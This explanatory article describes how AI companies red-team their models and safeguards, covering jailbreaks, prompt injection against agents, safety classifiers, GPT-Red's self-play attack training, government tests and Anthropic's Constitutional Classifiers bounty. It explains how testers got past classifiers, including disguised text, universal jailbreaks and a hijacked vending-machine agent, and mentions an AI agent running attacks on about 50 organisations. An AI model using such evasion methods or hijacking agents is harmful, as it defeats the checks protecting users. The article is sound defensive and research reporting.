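# Safety stress-testing and safeguards at AI companies, and why they can fail

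## What are red teams and safeguards at AI companies for?

Companies that sell access to large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, pay people to attack their own products. These people work as a red team, which means a group of people or programs that attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Armies and computer-security firms used the term long before AI companies did. Their colleagues at the AI companies build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or limit who can get that help. Examples include training a model to refuse requests, filters that cut off an exchange, identity checks and account bans.

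Red teams spend much of their effort on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak may work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so counts from different studies are hard to compare. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. The model may follow those instructions and forward the user's private messages.

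### Which harms get the strictest safeguards

AI companies forbid a long list of uses. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) sorted the misuse it had disrupted since December 2025 into seven areas, including scams, surveillance, influence operations and conventional weapons. The strictest safeguards cover only chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Biology is covered because the worst case could be so severe, which is the reason Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave for starting there. Cyberattacks are covered because a model could carry them out at scale. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI said its main concern was a model that searches for software flaws in bulk, on its own, and chains them into working attacks.

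Some harmful material has no innocent use, and a safeguard against it can be simple. Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Nobody can compile such a database for questions about viruses or software flaws, because the knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI gives the examples of malware analysis, vulnerability research and penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. Defenders depend on all of these, but attackers can use them too. Outside advisers told OpenAI that many kinds of vulnerability research should stay open to everyone, provided the work concerns software the user owns, open-source code or a laboratory set-up, and the output serves defence. These conditions are sensible, but often the only evidence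 of who owns the software is the user's own claim.

The same problem arises in biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives (harmless requests that get blocked). Virology and toxicology remained blocked, though plenty of ordinary medical research happens in both fields.

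### Capability tests and safeguard tests

To understand published test results, readers need to know whether the testers measured a model's capabilities or its safeguards. A capability test measures what the model can do without its safeguards, while a safeguard test measures whether an attacker can obtain that capability from the product customers receive.

Capability testers want a model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small trials from early 2025, on models that are now outdated, in which some participants planned a bioweapon acquisition scenario on paper with Claude's help and others had only the internet. One of the Claude versions was "helpful-only", a variant that the company had made less likely to refuse. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, though even the best plan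 contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The difference between such groups is an estimate of uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what the person could get from other available tools. A model can provide a lot of alarming biological information and still give little uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same material.

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic (2026) explained on its Transparency Hub that it ran its catastrophic-risk tests of the 5.1 generation on Mythos so that the results would reflect what the model itself can do. A test of that generation's safeguards would have to attack Fable.

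In a safeguard test, the red team attacks the full product. A serious test needs an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes method in response. Testing with a fixed list of old jailbreaks mostly shows whether the company has patched them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had expert red-teamers attack the biological safeguards. With sustained effort they got the model itself to fail, but a separate detector identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that the final launch configuration blocked every severe jailbreak found and verified during the testing.

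Some published figures are easy to misread. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model of October 2026, 61 forbidden cyber requests ten times each, and the model refused 84.3% of the time. The test covered only the model's own refusals, without the product's other safeguards. The remaining 15.7% therefore does not measure what the model is able to do or how often a customer would get forbidden help.

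Capability testing also gives testers a model with weaker safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions, following incidents in outside test environments.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a model to look for exploitable flaws in some server software and write a working attack for any it finds. The request goes through roughly the following checks, though their order differs somewhat between companies.

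The first safeguards apply to the user's account. Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, and both it and OpenAI offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's scheme for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organisations can apply for Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Companies can also tighten safeguards because of an account's history. OpenAI has its newest model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

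Next, the request goes to a safety classifier, a separate automated detector that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that decides only whether the material concerns cybersecurity and, if it does, passes it on for closer inspection. When a classifier raises an alarm, Anthropic can let the conversation continue but add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm.

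If the request gets through, the model itself may decline it because of refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that *clearly* enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as credential theft. The request in this example doesn't clearly do that, since the user may own the server, so a well-trained model might reasonably help.

An output classifier examines what the model has written. OpenAI's second-stage monitor sorts the answer into a category of cyber threat and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For users outside trusted access, the blocked categories include vulnerability research at scale and chained exploits, work that many defenders would like to do. Fable's classifiers also block exploit writing and penetration testing, and the customer then receives an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Some of this over-blocking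 is deliberate. Companies set classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Companies review logs after the model has answered because an attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent, and a filter that sees one request at a time will pass all of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from session to session. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) described a method that summarises each interaction, then examines the summaries together for patterns across an account. Such a review needs records, but some business customers pay for a service that keeps none. Anthropic's answer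 in November 2026 was to run the automated review on logs that the customer stores and encrypts.

Depending on what the reviewers find, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, move it to a stricter blocking setting, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. The company concedes that this is "a coarse tool" where the same activity can be defence or attack.

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards together so that an attacker must beat them all. It depends on the company running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A person who runs a copy at home goes through no account check, leaves no log with the developer, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

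### Who does the work

Anthropic splits the work between several groups. The Frontier Red Team mainly tests what models can do, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and its findings help the company decide which protections a model needs. The team works with governments on subjects where they hold the expertise or the secret information. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude's nuclear knowledge in a classified environment. Outside bodies also test models before release. For the 5.2 generation, these included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, which evaluates frontier models.

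Anthropic's Safeguards organisation looks after the product. It writes the Usage Policy, advises the staff who train the model, tests for forbidden outputs, runs the classifiers and acts against accounts. Its members come from policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence, and outside specialists on subjects such as terrorism and child safety help it test the policies. The organisation reports that evaluators examined a tool that lets Claude operate a computer and concluded that it could help people produce and spread spam. In response, the company built new detection before the launch and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

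In 2025, Anthropic introduced a smaller Safeguards Research Team with ten named members. The team studies the problems that the larger organisation faces: resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, and monitoring for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself.

OpenAI combines internal red-teaming, much of it automated, with outside campaigns and a round-the-clock programme that responds to new jailbreaks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for the risk. Google DeepMind does comparable work under its Frontier Safety Framework, and Microsoft has had a dedicated AI Red Team since 2018.

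### How a capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards

Strict safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so companies do not put them on every model. Each of the large developers has a safety framework, a published policy that names levels of dangerous capability in advance and ties protections to them. The company writes the framework, decides whether a model has reached a level, and can rewrite the framework later. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Safeguards can allow a company to sell a model that it considers dangerous without them. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published when Fable 5 went on sale in June.

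Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make *known* weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns *novel* ones. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as though it does. It took a similarly cautious approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It then turned on protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed their main elements: real-time classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual red-teaming with bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft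 of the model.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied on expert red-teamers, who found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made errors that a user without expertise would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the threshold. It still gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards, which restrict dual-use research as well as weapons work, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only the narrower set. Anthropic thus adjusts safeguards to its judgement of each model in finer steps than the two thresholds would suggest.

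OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. One is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The other is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

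GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive the rating, on 1 September 2026. It had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that benchmark material had reached the training data. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it assemble complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI obtained these capability results with a level of access that ordinary customers do not get.

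The rating required OpenAI to act during development as well as at release. The company delayed parts of Astra's training while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the internal measures include stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model. For the public version, the company trained the model to refuse more firmly and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. It limited the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, with plans to give verified defenders access later.

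## How does a company test its safeguards before and after release?

Companies usually start testing their safeguards some weeks before a launch and continue after it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their testing, and the main steps are similar.

### A campaign from threat to release

Testers first decide which harms they want to prevent and who they expect to attempt them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three cyber disasters: an intrusion into the computers that run industrial equipment, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. OpenAI assumes that the groups that might attempt these attacks, such as criminal gangs and mid-tier states, currently lack the skill, staff or money to succeed without getting caught. It also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals from attacking large numbers of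 poorly defended targets.

These assumptions determine what the testers look for. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every step will spend a lot of effort and get worse work from the model. This argument is probably weaker in biology, where a handful of good answers might greatly help a malicious person.

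The testers then need a set of requests that the safeguards should block and a marking scheme for the answers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied some of the biology requests and marking schemes, while other parts of the testing used experts' own schemes, matched to the company's categories of biological risk. OpenAI chose cyber requests near the boundary of its policy on the most severe kinds of help. The choice of requests matters because any safeguard looks good against blatant ones, and graders disagree about whether answers to ambiguous ones count as failures.

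Next, the company decides how much the testers may see. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside firms a connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This extra information helps testers find weak points quickly, but real attackers don't have it, so the hours a tester needed can't be used to estimate how long an attacker would need.

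Four private firms began test attacks on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card. They used both human experts and automated methods, and OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response to their findings while the testing continued.

Grading is hard because an answer can break the rules without giving the attacker anything useful. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, excludes jailbreaks in which the user supplies the forbidden material and asks only for a superficial change, since such a user learns nothing new. For GPT-5.6, the graders first checked whether an attack worked on several different requests. OpenAI then tried the promising attacks on long cyber tasks, where a jailbreak has to keep working for the whole task. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards includes a more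 direct measure of usefulness, an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak.

The company's engineers repair what the testers found. They can often block one exact attack quickly, but an adaptive attacker will try variations, so a good repair covers the whole class of attack and takes longer. The testers should then attack the repaired system again, but this step can go wrong for mundane reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking the final version, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

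Finally, the company decides whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. It can't wait until testing finds none. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, then launched the model, although AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A few hours is not much time by OpenAI's standard, even allowing for AISI's inside information.

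Testing continues after launch partly because of results like this. OpenAI keeps running its automated attacks against the live product, and its response team reproduces newly reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests the fixes. This approach depends on the company hearing about a serious jailbreak before someone does much damage with it.

### Who does the attacking

A company's own experts can start testing earliest. They can attack an unfinished safeguard, read internal logs and talk directly to the engineers who will fix any flaws. But they tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguard, and their employer wants to ship the product.

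Outside specialists are somewhat independent of the company whose safeguards they test. OpenAI likes to rehire firms that worked on its earlier launches, because they already understand its policy categories and safeguards and can build on their earlier attacks. This saves time, but a firm that depends on repeat business also has a reason to please its client.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Anthropic has run bounties through HackerOne, which manages them for software firms, while OpenAI has invited selected researchers to try to break its biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that bounties, which attract people with different ways of thinking, produce a high volume of varied reports, while specialist teams find the subtler flaws that require deep technical knowledge. A bounty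 costs little in prize money when the safeguards hold, but staff still have to sort through the reports and reproduce the credible ones. If a bounty draws few reports, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have decided that the prize wasn't worth their time.

Gray Swan, a start-up that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, has the largest crowd of testers. About 15,000 people use its platform, Arena, to compete at making AI models misbehave, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. One competitor, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, started because he found it funny to watch the models fail. He entered more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge.

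Crowd labour is therefore very cheap, at least in this case, and it produces data that Gray Swan can reuse. The company uses the Arena's human attacks to train an automated attacker called Shade and a filter that it sells to customers. Gray Swan has close ties to the firms it tests. Large AI developers provide most of its revenue, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the committee that oversees the safety of major launches. These ties limit the independence of Gray Swan's tests, though they don't show that the tests are lenient.

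Large-scale human testing can also create a security problem, because it may give many strangers access to a less protected model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes roughly 50,000 contractors who had such access, many of them hired through vendors with weak screening.

Government testers have secret expertise and don't depend on the developers for revenue. But working with them requires a company to share secret details of its defences and assign engineers to build special test versions. The work is voluntary, so the company can decide how much to share.

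Automated attackers are useful when there are too many possible attacks for people to cover, because they can try thousands of variations. However, they need a lot of computing power and a definition of success that a program can check. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers say that people still find attacks the company's automated attacker misses. One way they combine the two is to give the program an attack a person invented and have it search for all the variations.

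### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI built to attack other language models. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which a program improves by competing against opponents that are also improving.

In each round, the training system picks an ordinary task for a defending model, such as researching a question on the web or editing code. It also picks one place where outside material enters the task, such as a search result, an email body or a file. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data or delete a directory. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response until it has a version to submit or runs out of time.

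Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it into the task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes the original task, so it can't earn one by refusing to work. Training then makes both models more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

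In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. An attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks and stopped exploring, so the researchers trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each opponent's weak points.

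GPT-Red had some training in jailbreaks, but OpenAI put most of the effort into prompt injection. The main reason is the spread of agents, models that act on a user's behalf by browsing, reading email or running code. Every web page or message an agent reads could contain hidden instructions, so each new ability adds places to attack. Prompt injection also suits this kind of training because OpenAI could turn the many tasks it already uses to train its models into attack scenarios. A program can often check whether a file has been deleted or data has left the system, whereas scoring a jailbreak requires a grader to judge how harmful an answer is.

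The company says that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models, which would make it the largest documented safety training run. The researchers reran scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants with a single try at each attack, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans had. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of whole classes of attack that it has not found.

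GPT-Red was also tested on a working product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI did all this to make GPT-5.6 harder to hijack. It included GPT-Red's weaker attacks in that model's training and held back the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red attacked the model afresh in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. MIT Technology Review reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5, released in August 2025, and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. The percentages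 vary so much because the tests differ, and none of them is the chance that a real attacker would succeed. For example, the contest test left out the product's other safeguards, so attacking the product itself should be harder.

These results probably reflect a real improvement, but it is hard to know how far they extend beyond GPT-Red, which produced both GPT-5.6's training attacks and most of the test attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of a collection of attacks from the 2025 human contest, and the researchers judged the exception a grading error. However, the contestants wrote their attacks before the model existed and couldn't adapt to it. GPT-Red is also poor at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily, and it is not yet very good with images. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and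 Emerging Technology, called the results "very promising" but expects human expertise to remain important and would like to know where human testing is most needed.

### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI also used automation to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the search took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. This unit converts work on different chips into hours on an Nvidia A100, a common older AI processor. A thousand A100s would need about a month for the search.

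OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of tool calls. With the blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks while jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards running, the attacker still completed 10.0% of the tasks in the first internal campaign. After OpenAI added further protections, the success rate fell to 0%.

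This is a good example of how to handle a single finding in a testing campaign, because the same measure shows the damage before and after the repair. Counting forbidden answers would have revealed much less about whether an attacker could finish a long task. However, the 0% applies to only one attack, so it does not contradict AISI's discovery of jailbreaks in the same model. An automated search covers only the kinds of attack its designers set it up to explore, and an expert who thinks of a different kind may find a jailbreak in an afternoon.

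### What government testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The models are now outdated, but the accounts are still useful because they link particular flaws to the access testers had and the repairs that followed.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer for its user. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them understand the design, and they then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, these flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

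At first, CAISI thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The team needed experts in both ordinary software security and AI models, because neither kind of weakness was enough alone. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help search for flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

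AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards lasted longer. It began in May and covered ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The testers had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the safety monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI could switch off individual protections so that AISI could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed the system between rounds of attack.

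AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports to OpenAI. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Several flaws were mistakes in how the product was set up, which let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. Testing the model alone would not have found these. OpenAI doesn't say how long each repair took, though the weekly schedule suggests days or weeks.

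By the end of the test, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the test. An ordinary user who set off that many alarms from one account would probably have been banned before finishing the attack. OpenAI also ran three other campaigns on its biology safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of testing in total.

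Both institutes attacked successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's main safety classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The institutes also saw the classifiers' scores for each exchange and had descriptions of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

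The testers found that prompt injection could make the early classifiers miss harmful material completely, and Anthropic patched this. They also found several ways to disguise harmful text from the classifiers, which led to better detection. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it decided that blocking that jailbreak individually would leave the underlying weakness in place. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical periods but did not report how long its repairs took, so its speed cannot be compared with OpenAI's repair time of one business day.

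The companies wrote both accounts, and each had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. Still, they admit that the government teams, both before and after release, broke safeguards the companies had already tested. Much of what the teams found also depended on access that the companies were free to refuse.

### Ten days in February 2025

A release can also depend on a capability test. TIME (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 because a biology trial gave ambiguous results. Booth, one of the story's two reporters, says in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters and conducted nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers.

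An uplift trial could easily give an unclear result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one of Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trials, though not necessarily the one behind the delay. Each group had eight to ten contractors and up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme. In groups this small, one unusually able participant can shift the average, and a higher mark for a written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

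Anthropic also had reason to take a worrying result seriously, because Claude's abilities were rising fast. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. When a model improves that quickly, a reassuring result from an earlier trial is soon out of date.

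A ten-day delay costs fairly little in lost sales and gives staff time to examine the evidence, but it can't resolve this kind of doubt if the trial was too small. Three months later, Anthropic relied on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 instead of waiting for certainty. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model had done better than its predecessors in internal tests of how well it could advise novices on biological weapons.

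That decision therefore depended more on the strength of the safeguards, which made the safeguard tests more important too. Anthropic has since changed its policy. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that, under the February 2026 version, the company promises to pause development of a model it thinks is unsafe only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. It can still choose to wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

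## How does a safety classifier work?

A safety classifier scores each text by how likely it is to be dangerous, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold set by the company. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented example. Anthropic published the first version in early 2025 and a redesign in January 2026, each with a long paper on how it works and how it fared against attackers.

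Training the main model to refuse every dangerous request would avoid the need for a separate classifier, but the training may not work in new settings. Anthropic trained models on successful attacks so that they would refuse similar ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that what the models learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier is also easier to maintain, because the company can retrain it after a new attack without changing the main model.

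### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-English list of the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a user who may ask how to make mustard but not how to make mustard gas. The chemical-weapons list in the paper forbids help with obtaining or producing certain chemicals. It also names dozens of permitted subjects, from the chemistry of baking to laboratory safety.

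A classifier learns from examples, and a company would struggle to collect enough real requests for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore uses a helpful-only model, a language model that rarely refuses, to write requests for every category on the list and then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals, because they would train the classifier incorrectly. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, the team adds a large amount of ordinary, harmless text from contractors.

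The list needs permitted categories as well as forbidden ones, because without them a classifier could easily learn to treat all talk of chemistry as suspicious. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving out the permitted categories also made the classifier worse at stopping attacks. This is probably because a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons work needs a laxer threshold to keep false positives down, which lets more attacks through.

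To cover a new danger, the company edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. The classifiers improved with larger models, more training data and more kinds of rewriting, so Anthropic could increase protection by using more computing power.

### Checking the request and the answer separately

The 2025 version had two classifiers, which Anthropic made by training a Claude model further. The input classifier read the whole request before the main model began to answer. It looked for forbidden subjects and for attempts to make the model answer in a form the second classifier couldn't understand.

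Classifying outputs was harder because chatbots show their answers while they are still writing them. Scoring only the complete answer would have made the user wait for it, so the output classifier produced a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimated, from the text so far, the chance that the *complete* answer would be harmful. As soon as a score passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off.

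Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label for the whole answer, even though a dangerous answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Anthropic started by training on the score at every token, then gradually shifted towards the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in use, because a decision to stop an answer can't be reversed. Training on the highest score alone was unstable because the classifier learned from only one point in each text at a time.

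When a classifier stops an answer midway, the user may already have seen harmful information. Anthropic examined this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 117 of them (about 1.2%), an automated judge found harmful information in the part the user would have seen before the cut.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited actively participated over two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a description of the system's design, and an offer of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is based on the lower end of that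 interval.

A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of key points from an unprotected model's answers. An attack counted as universal if it got answers to all ten questions that scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports described a universal attack, though nine described attacks that got more than six answers at that level. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no single report had more than five that qualified, and the most successful attacker reached six by combining several reports.

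Even these partial successes probably overstate what the attackers got. In many of the best reports, attackers exploited the grading by watering down the question or by producing answers so long that they were bound to contain some of the key points. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The bounty therefore showed that attackers struggle against an extremely strict classifier. It would be more useful to know how they would do against one that customers could tolerate.

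One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error. The system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output. Anthropic attributes the error to the surrounding software, not the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

Sharma and colleagues also re-ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% when the input classifier was then added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low because many attackers had changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer. Refusal training made little difference here, though the attackers were trying hard to get round it.

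The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a technique that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasoned, much as OpenAI does about cyberattacks, that a novice would need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume, from the best attacker's results, that the classifiers let through full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over 50 steps, a 77% chance per step instead of 95% makes success about 36,000 times less likely. The paper gives the reduction as about five orders of magnitude.

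The same arithmetic gives only about a threefold reduction for a five-step process, so Willison's objection is stronger for short processes. The researchers also acknowledge that the model treats a failed step as final, while a real novice could ask again.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least the first question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

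Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. They could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal without expertise would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who were repeatedly flagged and fixed the weaknesses they found. But the prizes were modest, and a well-funded group could spend far longer than a week on an attack.

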